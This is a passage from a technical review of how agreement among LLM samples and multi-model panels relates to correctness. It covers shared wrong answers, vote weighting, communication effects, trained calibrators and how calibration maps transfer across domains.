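Samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer even if they are independent. If a model gives one wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, 50 independent samples will nearly always show about 90% agreement on it. Alternatively, something the samples in a run share, such as the wording of the prompt, may make them agree more than the model's usual answer frequencies would predict.

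Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, separated these two sources. A run here is one batch of samples on one question, and the method needs at least two runs per question:

1. Set aside one run whose plurality answer was wrong.
2. Use the other runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer to that question.
3. Simulate many new runs by drawing independent votes at those rates.
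4. Keep the simulated runs with a wrong plurality answer, and compare their average agreement with that of the real wrong runs.

The result is a ratio:

φ = (average agreement in simulated wrong runs) / (average agreement in real wrong runs)

If φ is 1, stable preferences are enough to produce all the observed agreement, while a lower value leaves some of it unexplained. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, agreement averaged about 0.86 in the real wrong runs and 0.79 in the simulated ones, so φ was 0.92.

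In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, φ ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. The researchers then collected new data from five open models, including Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma4-31B, using one prompt and four runs of 32 samples per question. In the new data, φ was between 1.00 and 1.06 for all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Using another simulation, they traced the small excess over 1 to the limited number of runs available for estimating preferences.

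Repeated samples from these open models behaved like independent draws from a fixed distribution of answers. Taking more samples would give a more precise estimate of that distribution but would not show whether the most common answer was right.

The lower values for GPT-4.1 may come from differences between Ding's participants. If each person's prompt shifts the model's preferences, samples in the same run will agree more than an average over several people's runs predicts. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary from run to run, simulated agreement on AIME rose to between 1.4 and 2.1 times the observed level. Such variation could easily account for the gap, but this version overshoots and so does not fit the data well. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure, since all the GPT-4.1 data came from many people's prompts and all the open-model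 data from one.

The method does not explain why a model tends to give a particular wrong answer. For a panel, it matters more whether other models tend to give the same one.

### Different models with the same mistake

AI models often give the same wrong answer. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The last column shows an estimate of how often their wrong answers would match by chance, given how often each model chose each answer letter when it was wrong.

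| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically clear for Haiku and Sonnet but could be due to chance for Opus. Each model's own samples also tended to agree strongly on these shared wrong answers, with agreement of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

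Bahuguna summarises similar results from a different team, also led by a Zhang, that tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models were right about nine times in ten. For 60% of their errors, a model's answers to reworded versions of the question agreed at least 80% of the time. The two models shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

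Larger collections of models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. For 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Some of the extra agreement must come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

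Some pairs of models barely count as two votes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Someone choosing a panel of models from different companies could easily have included both.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested a larger panel of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 were right on 95 questions and wrong on five. If their errors had been independent, their individual error rates imply that all 15 would fail together on about one question in three billion. Even if the models all chose the same wrong option on each of those five questions, 95 of 100 unanimous answers would be right. Unanimous answers were therefore at least 95% accurate, but they covered no more than a third of the questions.

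#### Agreement on matters of judgement

Models' errors can overlap even more when the task requires interpretation. In Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), *Agreement Is Not Validity*, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions in which a student had given a wrong answer. Each model attributed the wrong answer to one of five causes, such as a gap in understanding or a slip in applying the right method, or reported too little evidence to tell. Two trained people labelled the same excerpts and settled their disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

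The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected score where 1 means complete agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human labels. A majority vote of the three scored 0.57, no better than the best single model. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a stronger model run at maximum reasoning effort, scored 0.59.

The three models shared a bias towards diagnosing a gap in understanding. Whichever other category the human label gave, this was their most common mistake. They also labelled only 9% to 10% of the excerpts as having too little evidence, compared with 21% in the human labels. In one excerpt, the student correctly stated two steps of a division before the recording became unclear, so the final answer could not be recovered. All three models still diagnosed a gap in understanding.

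The human labels are an uncertain standard. Before the two people discussed their differences, their kappa was only 0.59, about the same as the models had with the final labels. The researchers also deliberately picked many hard cases. They gave every model the same instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have made the models' labels more alike. So the kappas alone do not prove that the models were wrong wherever they differed from people. The unclear recording is stronger evidence of error, because it did not give enough support for any diagnosis.

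### Why models share wrong answers

#### Shared training data

Models trained on much of the same text may learn the same misconceptions, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Accurate models tend to share errors even when they come from different companies and have different architectures, and similar training data could explain this. They may also share errors because they answer the ordinary questions correctly, so most of their remaining errors are on misleading or defective questions.

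The Colombian study grouped its models by how often they chose the same option and found that the strongest ones clustered together, regardless of which company made them. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems, because the comparison included correct answers. Two models that are each right on 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80%, even if they never make the same mistake.

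#### Conventions and tempting options

Liu's GPQA cases suggest that models can share defaults, such as reporting energy per mole, that are sensible in general but do not fit a particular question. Clearer wording, such as specifying the units, could prevent some of these errors.

Multiple-choice questions include wrong options designed to be plausible. In the Colombian benchmark, models did badly when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they tended to choose a specific option instead. Two of the five questions that every model missed had such an answer. A shared preference for certain positions in the list can also increase agreement, but shuffling the options removes that effect.

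#### Missing information

Models sometimes lack the information they need to answer a question reliably. Among the ten hardest Colombian questions, two referred to a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling from after their training data ended. The models still had to choose an option, so they could guess the same one. Supplying the document or the ruling would fix this, but polling more models without it would only add more guesses.

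#### Faulty answer keys

In other cases the panel may be right and the answer key wrong. For one of Ding's GPQA questions, the key lists B as correct, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D. One of the ten hardest Colombian questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and the researchers judged that two others were ambiguous or depended on contested legal doctrine.

Grading against another model's answers causes the opposite problem, because any mistake that model shares with the panel counts as correct. When *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers to grade the others, the less accurate models received inflated scores, especially those from the same company as the grader. A calibration map fitted to such labels would miss many of the errors that unanimous panels make.

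### Why a larger panel may not help

Suppose 2% of questions are traps, on which every model gives the same wrong answer. On the other 98%, the models err independently and each is right 90% of the time. With a trap share t, an accuracy a on ordinary questions and M models, the probability that a unanimous answer is right is

P(correct | unanimous) = (1 − t)·a^M / ((1 − t)·a^M + t)

This leaves out the chance that all the models happen to make the same mistake on an ordinary question, which is negligible for five or more models. With t = 0.02 and a = 0.9, the formula gives:

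| Models | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.9% of questions | 2% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 34.2% | 2% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 2% | 85.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2% | 20.2% |

Adding models makes unanimity less reliable here. Twenty models that are each right 90% of the time usually produce a few dissenting votes on an ordinary question, but they all agree on a trap. A unanimous vote from a very large panel therefore suggests the question may be a trap. The panel's overall accuracy does not fall. With 20 models, the plurality answer is right on 98% of all questions, and an 18–2 vote is almost certainly correct.

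Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) made this argument about evidence in general in *Too Good to Be True*, with examples from archaeology, criminal trials and cryptography. They showed that even a small chance of systematic failure can make confidence fall as unanimous evidence accumulates.

Liu's formula leads to the opposite conclusion because it has no complete traps. Each model has some chance, however small, of getting any question right, so the shared-error floor falls towards zero as the panel grows. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.47, the chance that a unanimous answer is right rises from 81% with four models to 85% with eight and 90% with 20, even if all wrong models give the same answer.

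Real panels probably fall between these two cases. In Liu's results, unanimous votes were more reliable than split ones. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for 3–1 votes, and on MATH-500 the figures were about 99.5% and 89%. If traps were the only source of shared errors, split votes would be more reliable, because any dissent would prove that a question was not a trap. But the five Colombian questions that all 15 models got wrong suggest that some questions come close to being complete traps, whether because of the models or the questions themselves.

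Four models are too few to show what would happen with 20. A user considering a larger panel can use resolved questions to measure how often unanimous answers are right for panels of three, five, ten and more models drawn from the same pool. If that accuracy falls as the panels grow, a calibration map that always gives more agreement a higher probability will be overconfident about unanimous answers. Platt scaling with a positive slope has this flaw. Isotonic regression can only give the top levels of agreement the same probability, but a table of observed accuracy can give a unanimous vote a lower probability than a vote with one or two dissenters.

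## Accounting for which models agree and whether they saw each other's answers

Vote share counts every panel member's answer equally. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even when members err independently, the count is sufficient only if they are equally accurate. The count is even less informative when members share mistakes or influence one another. Two panels with the same vote share can therefore warrant very different levels of confidence.

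### Weighting votes by accuracy

If models err independently, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by the log odds that the model is right, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives for questions with two options. With m equally tempting wrong options, a model with accuracy p has the weight

w = ln(p·m / (1 − p))

In the earlier example of a four-option question, each vote from an 80% accurate model multiplied the odds by 12. The weight is the logarithm of that factor, ln 12 = 2.48, so adding weights is the same as multiplying factors. A model that does worse than guessing has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the option it chose.

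In one example, both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely in advance. Model A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time, so their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The probability that an answer is right is σ(total weight for it − total weight against it), where σ is the S-shaped function from Platt scaling.

| Votes for yes | Vote against | Vote share of yes | Net weight | Probability that yes is right |
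|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 0.67 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| B and C | A | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

Both rows show a 2–1 vote, but in the second the dissenter is more likely to be right than the majority. When all members are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain vote is then the best rule. Weighting therefore adds nothing for repeated samples from one model and little for models of similar accuracy.

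The accuracies normally come from resolved questions, but Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimated them without an answer key. Their procedure repeatedly uses the current estimates of the models' accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, then updates each model's accuracy to the average probability that its answers are right. Nine models of up to 3 billion parameters, combined in this way, answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, 2 percentage points more than the best single model. Weights fitted with an answer key did not do significantly better.

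However, the resulting probabilities were far too high, with an average confidence of 0.991 and an ECE of 0.223. The calculation assumes independent errors and considers only answers that some panel member gave, so a unanimous answer always gets a probability of 1. Unlabelled questions can help a panel choose an answer, but turning its score into a usable probability still requires questions with known answers.

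### When two models are nearly the same

Log-odds weights count shared mistakes more than once. Suppose models X, X′ and Y are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so each vote has a weight of 1.39. X and X′ answer yes, and Y answers no. If all three err independently, yes is right with probability 0.80.

But suppose X′ is a near-copy that repeats X's answer 90% of the time and otherwise answers independently, so that their error correlation is 0.9. The probability that both answer yes is then 0.784 if yes is right and 0.184 if it is wrong. Their joint weight is ln(0.784/0.184) = 1.45, barely more than one model's weight, and the probability that yes is right drops to 0.52.

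A formula from survey statistics gives a quick correction. It converts k correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For X and X′, this gives 2/1.9 = 1.05 votes and a combined weight of 1.46, which is almost the exact value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.6 independent votes.

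The effective number of votes predicts reasonably well how accurate unanimous answers were. The average member was right on 67.5% of the items. With nine independent votes at that accuracy, a unanimous answer would be right more than 99.9% of the time, while 2.18 votes give about 92%. Of the 319 unanimous answers, 90.9% were right. A single average correlation will not always work this well, because it does not measure how often all the members are wrong on the same item.

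In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested two ways to correct the weights, using 17 models that answer questions about images. Five of the models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL. The first way has the models in each family vote among themselves, then counts the family's result as one weighted vote. The second divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to a power r. With r = 1, X and X′ would share the weight of one vote, and "yes" would have a probability of 0.50, close to the correct 0.52. Bugaud used a milder correction, r = 0.4, and gave extra weight to families with a strong member.

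The gains in accuracy were small. The milder correction added 0.17 to 0.31 percentage points over ordinary log-odds weights on three tests. A version of the family vote that gave strong families more weight gained 0.49 points on one test but lost 0.60 on another, which required reading text in images. The large Qwen family was especially good at that task, so reducing its influence lowered accuracy.

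Models from different families can also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Weights based on measured correlations avoid this problem but are hard to estimate, since a panel of 15 models has 105 pairs. On one test, one such method closed a fifth of the gap between the nine judges' accuracy and that of simulated independent voters, but it did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

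Logistic regression can instead fit all the weights together, so that models that are near-copies of each other share weight automatically. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the size of 15 models' fitted weights correlated with how independent their errors were (rank correlation 0.48) but hardly at all with their accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the weights were negative. A negative weight can make sense for a model that mostly repeats other models' errors, because subtracting its vote removes some of the shared error. These weights therefore don't measure how good each model is.

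### What changes when models communicate

Even models with different training can stop providing separate evidence once they read one another's answers. Huang and colleagues compared panels that answered independently with four arrangements in which members communicated. They call the resulting problem communication-induced overconfidence, the opposite of the underconfidence that arises when scattered wrong answers make the vote share too low. The table shows how much each arrangement added to the error correlation between members, and the ECE of raw vote share averaged over the five benchmarks.

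| Arrangement | What members see before giving a final answer | Added error correlation | ECE of raw vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | – | 0.180 |
| Hub and spokes | One member sees all the others' answers | 0.01 | 0.176 |
| Tree | Members above the bottom level each see two answers from the level below | 0.07 | 0.148 |
| Debate | All members see one another's first answers and may revise their own | 0.12 | 0.146 |
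| Chain | Each member sees all earlier answers | 0.18 | 0.195 |

Communication made errors more correlated but did not always worsen calibration. A likely reason is that discussion makes members agree more, which raises the vote share. This improves calibration when the share was too low, as on GSM8K, and worsens it when the share was already too high, as on TruthfulQA. The chain's ECE was the highest on average and varied most between benchmarks.

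A panel's average accuracy can hide these changes. On TruthfulQA, 32% of the members that were right when answering alone became wrong in a chain, while 9% of those that were wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 points because far more members were wrong to begin with. On GSM8K, only 6% of right answers became wrong, and 55% of wrong ones became right. The final vote doesn't show which members were corrected and which were misled.

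Asking the models how confident they are after a discussion does not solve the problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Even when the final answer was wrong, confidence finished at close to 90%.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that changing which models communicated with each other, the network, made little difference to their final answers. He ran groups of 12 copies of the same small model for eight rounds and measured the probability they assigned to claims such as goldfish having a three-second memory. Changing the network moved the final probability for false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In larger simulations based on eight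 models' measured responses, the groups ended up believing the false claims for four of the eight models.

This does not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues. Dhayalkar compared networks in which every member communicated repeatedly, and he tracked the group's average belief. Huang and colleagues included panels with no communication and measured whether members failed on the same questions. Dhayalkar also found that the wording of messages could change a group's final belief. A calibration map for a panel that communicates should therefore be specific to that panel's models, message format, number of rounds and network.

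### Comparing each panel with an independent version of itself

To separate the effects of communication from similarities that already existed, Huang and colleagues built a calibrator called CAGE-CAL. It works as follows:

1. Run the panel on a question with communication, and run the same members on the same question without it.
2. Represent the communicating panel as a graph with one node per member. Each node records the member's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, whether it supports the plurality answer, and a compact description of its answer. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.
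3. Link members that communicated or whose successes and failures were correlated on the 20 most similar training questions. Also group members that share a base model, a prompting style, an answer or a source of messages.
4. Build a matching graph from the independent run, leaving out the communication links.
5. Use a neural network to turn each graph into a list of numbers, and subtract the independent list from the communicating one. The difference represents what communication changed.
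6. Train the network to predict whether the plurality answer is right from both lists, their difference and a label for the benchmark.

Training used 300 questions per benchmark. Another 100 were used to choose among trained versions and to fit a final calibration map for each benchmark. The next table compares the results with those of DiscoUQ-LLM, the strongest earlier trained method, which uses summary measures of disagreement. All figures are averages over the five benchmarks.

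| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 | 0.190 |
| Vote share with scaling-binning | 0.070 | 0.726 | 0.150 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM | 0.071 | 0.735 | 0.144 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 | 0.112 |

The main improvement was in ranking, and it varied widely by benchmark. Compared with DiscoUQ-LLM, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.90 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 0.64 to 0.78 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 on GSM8K.

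Little of this gain seems to come from the comparison with an independent panel. A version with only the communicating panel's graph had an AUROC of 0.813. Adding the independent graph raised it to 0.819, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the groups and a revised training objective raised it to 0.836. BIG-Bench Hard mixes 23 kinds of task, and the graphs contain information about the answers and about similar training questions. The calibrator may therefore have partly learned which kinds of question the panel often gets wrong.

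Huang and colleagues also tested CAGE-CAL on communication arrangements it had not seen in training or validation, leaving out one of the five at a time. Its average ECE was 0.066, compared with 0.158 for DiscoUQ-LLM, and its average AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.723. When the omitted arrangement was the independent panel, its AUROC was still 0.84, although there was no communication to correct for. This again suggests that much of the advantage comes from the other information in the graphs.

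The test does not show that the calibrator would work on a new subject. The calibrator had trained on questions from the same five benchmarks, received a label identifying each question's benchmark, and used a final map fitted to that benchmark. A question about contract law, for example, would have no matching label or map.

### Calibrators that read the answers

Other trained calibrators use what the models wrote instead of who communicated with whom. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. It was trained to read a question together with several models' answers and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers tested it on a group of seven small models and a group of five large ones, using four question-answering datasets. Another language model graded the answers used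 for training.

No method was consistently best. With a standard training objective, the version that read several models' answers beat the competing methods most often. With focal loss, which gives more weight to answers whose predicted probability was far from the outcome, a version that read only one model's answers did best overall. Other models' answers were therefore not essential, and much of the useful information may have been in the wording of the question and answer.

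Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a calibrator on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its inputs included the similarity of the models' replies, scores for the quality of their reasoning, and each model's past accuracy. It chose the answer with the highest predicted probability and averaged 60.3% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. Its Brier score was about 10% better than the best single model's, but Kallem did not compare it with a calibrated vote share.

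These results need independent confirmation because parts of the description are inconsistent. Kallem reports sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. In one of his examples, most models repeat a myth about vaccines while two others answer cautiously, which is impossible with a panel of three.

### A second model's surprise

A second model can also check an answer without producing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave a second model the question and the first model's answer and measured how improbable it found each token. They call the result cross-model perplexity:

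perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability that the second model assigns to token t, given the question and the earlier tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. A higher perplexity suggests a wrong answer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of small open models, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. But checking whether the second model gave the same answer worked at least as well. The table covers pairs whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points.

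| Test | AUROC of cross-model perplexity | AUROC of answer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting text | 0.679 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without one | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.623 | 0.898 |

Perplexity requires less computation because the second model reads an answer instead of writing one, which saves the most when answers include long reasoning. But it can also give low confidence to a correct answer with unusual wording, and it fails when the second model shares the first one's mistake. For Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, checked by Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Perplexity also needs a fitted map to convert it to a probability.

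### When vote share is enough

The methods differ greatly in how much data and access they require:

| Method | Resolved questions | Access to the models | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share with a fitted map | A few hundred | Final answers | A probability |
| Weights from Rozza and colleagues | None for the weights | Final answers, preferably several per model | A chosen answer and an overconfident probability |
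| CAGE-CAL | 400 per benchmark | Answers, token probabilities, a record of who saw what, and an extra independent run | A probability |
| Calibrator from Xia and colleagues | About 1,000 to 2,000 per dataset | Answer text | A probability for each model's answer |
| Calibrator from Kallem | 800 per dataset | Full replies and token probabilities | A probability for each model's answer |
| Cross-model perplexity | None | One model's answer and another's token probabilities | A ranking |

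For a fixed panel of similarly accurate models that answer separately, a fitted map from vote share to confidence is usually enough. In Huang and colleagues' tests, scaling-binning on vote share was as well calibrated as DiscoUQ-LLM. A more complex method is worth trying when agreement is a poor guide to which answers are more likely to be correct and the application depends on finding the doubtful ones.

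The first round of a debate already consists of independent answers, so a user who saves them can use the comparison behind CAGE-CAL without a neural network or an extra run. The user can then measure how often a unanimous final answer is right when the panel began unanimous, and separately when it began split. Each group needs enough questions with known answers.

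## Applying a fitted map to new domains and new models

A calibration map can fail in three ways when applied to another subject or to a panel that includes a new model. Two of these failures can be corrected without a new answer key, but each correction depends on something else staying constant.

### Three kinds of change

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of questions changes but the panel's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same. In the invented example of 500 questions, suppose that 160 of the 260 unanimous answers were about arithmetic, with 154 of them right, and 100 were about chemistry, with 80 right. The overall accuracy is then the 0.90 used so far. If a fifth of the unanimous answers in a new batch are about arithmetic and the rest are about chemistry, the confidence should be 0.2 × 0.9625 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.83. This calculation requires knowing the subject of each new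 question but not its correct answer. It assumes that accuracy within each subject stays the same and that the old questions cover every subject in the new batch.

The base accuracy, the share of questions on which the plurality answer is right, may also change. If right and wrong answers are each still unanimous as often as before, this change is called label shift. The votes on the new questions are then enough to estimate the new base accuracy.

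Finally, the relation between agreement and correctness may change, for example because all the models share a misconception about the new subject. Afrin and Shihab prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) that unlabelled questions alone cannot correct this. To apply their argument to votes, suppose a panel is unanimous on every new question. The votes would look the same whether the panel was right on 25% of the questions or 75%, so any confidence a method assigns must be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

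Measuring accuracy in the new domain may not reveal this change either. In another of their examples, half the answers have a confidence of 0.25 and half have 0.75, and both match how often those answers are right in the original domain. In the new domain, the low-confidence answers are right 75% of the time and the high-confidence ones 25%. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

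### Correcting for a new base accuracy

Of the 418 correct answers in the 500-question example, 234 were unanimous, or 56%. Of the 82 wrong answers, 26 were unanimous, or 32%. Unanimity was therefore 1.77 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the base accuracy a:

odds that a unanimous answer is right = 1.77 × a / (1 − a)

At the original base accuracy of 83.6%, the odds are 1.77 × 5.10 = 9, which is a confidence of 0.90. If base accuracy falls to 50% and the ratio holds, the odds are 1.77 and the confidence is 1.77/2.77 = 0.64. The same calculation works at every level:

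| Models that agree | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Ratio | Confidence at 83.6% base accuracy | Confidence at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 56.0% | 31.7% | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 4 of 5 | 22.5% | 19.5% | 1.15 | 0.855 | 0.54 |
| 3 of 5 | 14.4% | 24.4% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 2 of 5 | 7.2% | 24.4% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Using the old map on the new questions would give an ECE of 0.31. With Platt scaling, the correction leaves the slope A unchanged and lowers B by ln(0.836/0.164) = 1.63, from −0.71 to −2.34. B therefore depends on the base accuracy of the questions used for fitting, and it still reflects that accuracy when the map is applied to a new subject.

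The new base accuracy, a, can be estimated from a small labelled sample or from the votes. The expected share of unanimous answers is 0.56a + 0.32(1 − a), so a fall in that share from 52% to 44% implies a has dropped to about 0.5. The estimate from votes is imprecise because unanimity is fairly common among wrong answers too. Even with 500 new questions, its standard error is about 0.09.

Afrin and Shihab tested a correction of this kind on judge ratings, in which AI models state the probability that another model's answer is right. In simulated data where only the base accuracy changed, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Knowing the true base accuracy would have lowered it to 0.173. A Platt map fitted on one real task improved the average Brier score on another by 0.052, but adding the correction made the score 0.023 worse than with no map.

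### Why the ratio changes too

New questions often change how right and wrong answers produce agreement, as well as how many answers are right. Liu's results for one panel of four models give very different ratios on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base accuracy | Correct answers that were unanimous | Wrong answers that were unanimous | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
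| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 88% | 9% | 9.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |

GSM8K and MATH-500 have almost the same base accuracy, but their ratios differ by a factor of five. Unanimous mistakes may be common on GSM8K because the few questions the panel missed were misleading or faulty. The MATH-500 ratio is uncertain because it depends on only two unanimous mistakes. On OlympiadBench, where the questions are harder, the models were also less often unanimous when the plurality answer was right.

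Unanimous answers on OlympiadBench were right 92.5% of the time. A map fitted on GSM8K would have predicted 98.5%. Correcting it for base accuracy would have lowered the prediction to 84%, which is further from the observed rate. The same correction would have improved the prediction of a map fitted on MATH-500, lowering it from 99.5% to 96%. Without labels from the new domain, a user could not have known whether the correction would help or hurt.

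### Moving a map between subjects

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a map fitted to agreement. They drew 20 answers per question from each of five open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the score. They fitted Platt scaling on one dataset and applied it to all three (MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test). The table shows the average reduction in calibration error.

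| Map fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

These figures measure the map only indirectly. A language model reworded each answer to convey the calibrated confidence, and three models then rated how confident the wording sounded. The reductions are relative to the original wording, not to raw vote share.

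Every transfer helped, mainly because raw agreement was too high on all three datasets. It exceeded accuracy by about 0.33 on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and maps fitted on one worked well on the other. On MMLU the excess was only 0.18, so the MMLU map corrected too little on the other two datasets. A map fitted on a dataset where vote share is too low, as Huang and colleagues found on GSM8K, would raise confidence on these three datasets when it should be lowered.

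The 62% reduction on MMLU is weak evidence that a map from another subject can beat a subject's own map. The reported percentages and absolute reductions imply that the other subject's map cut the error from about 0.33 to about 0.125, while MMLU's own map cut it from about 0.21 to about 0.10, leaving the smaller error.

#### From easy questions to hard ones

A map fitted on one dataset can improve calibration on a second, even when a map fitted on the second worsens it on the first. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested transfer between GSM8K and GSMHard, a harder set of mathematics questions. Their confidence score was the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its final answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of GSM8K questions correctly and 35% of GSMHard questions. An isotonic map fitted on GSM8K lowered the model's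 ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413, while GSMHard's own map lowered it to 0.064. The map fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355.

The raw scores were too high on both sets. The GSM8K map lowered them by too little for GSMHard, while the GSMHard map lowered them by far too much for GSM8K. The remaining errors are not much smaller than the 0.47 difference in accuracy between the sets, so that difference could account for most of them. Isotonic maps for Qwen3-4B followed the same pattern, although temperature scaling helped that model slightly in both directions.

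#### Platt, beta and isotonic maps under shift

Changing the type of map does not prevent drift. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They fitted Platt, beta and isotonic maps on 500 labelled questions and applied them to harder questions, another task or another subject. MATH is a collection of competition problems sorted by difficulty. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the Brier score when answers are either right or wrong. The last column gives the error for an isotonic map fitted on 250 labelled questions from the new set.

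| Change | Model | Raw score | Platt | Beta | Isotonic | Isotonic, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to harder MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.195 |
| GSM8K to MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| GSM8K to MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.160 |
| General knowledge and history to science | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.325 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.082 |
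| General knowledge and history to science | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.253 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.113 |

Within each row, the three transferred maps differ by less than 0.01. All three made Qwen's scores worse when moved from GSM8K to MATH. They helped most on science, where the raw scores were so poor that almost any sensible map would have improved them.

#### When raw scores are already good

The judge ratings in Afrin and Shihab's audit support this explanation. The audit covered 1,176 transfers among eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarisation, with 13 judges. In the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small open models as judges, a Platt map from another task made the Brier score worse 34% of the time. Four stronger judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had better raw scores, and transferred maps made them worse 55% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best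 raw scores, transferred Platt maps raised the average Brier score by 0.052. Each map was fitted to only 24 items, so some of the harm must come from noisy fitting rather than the change of task.

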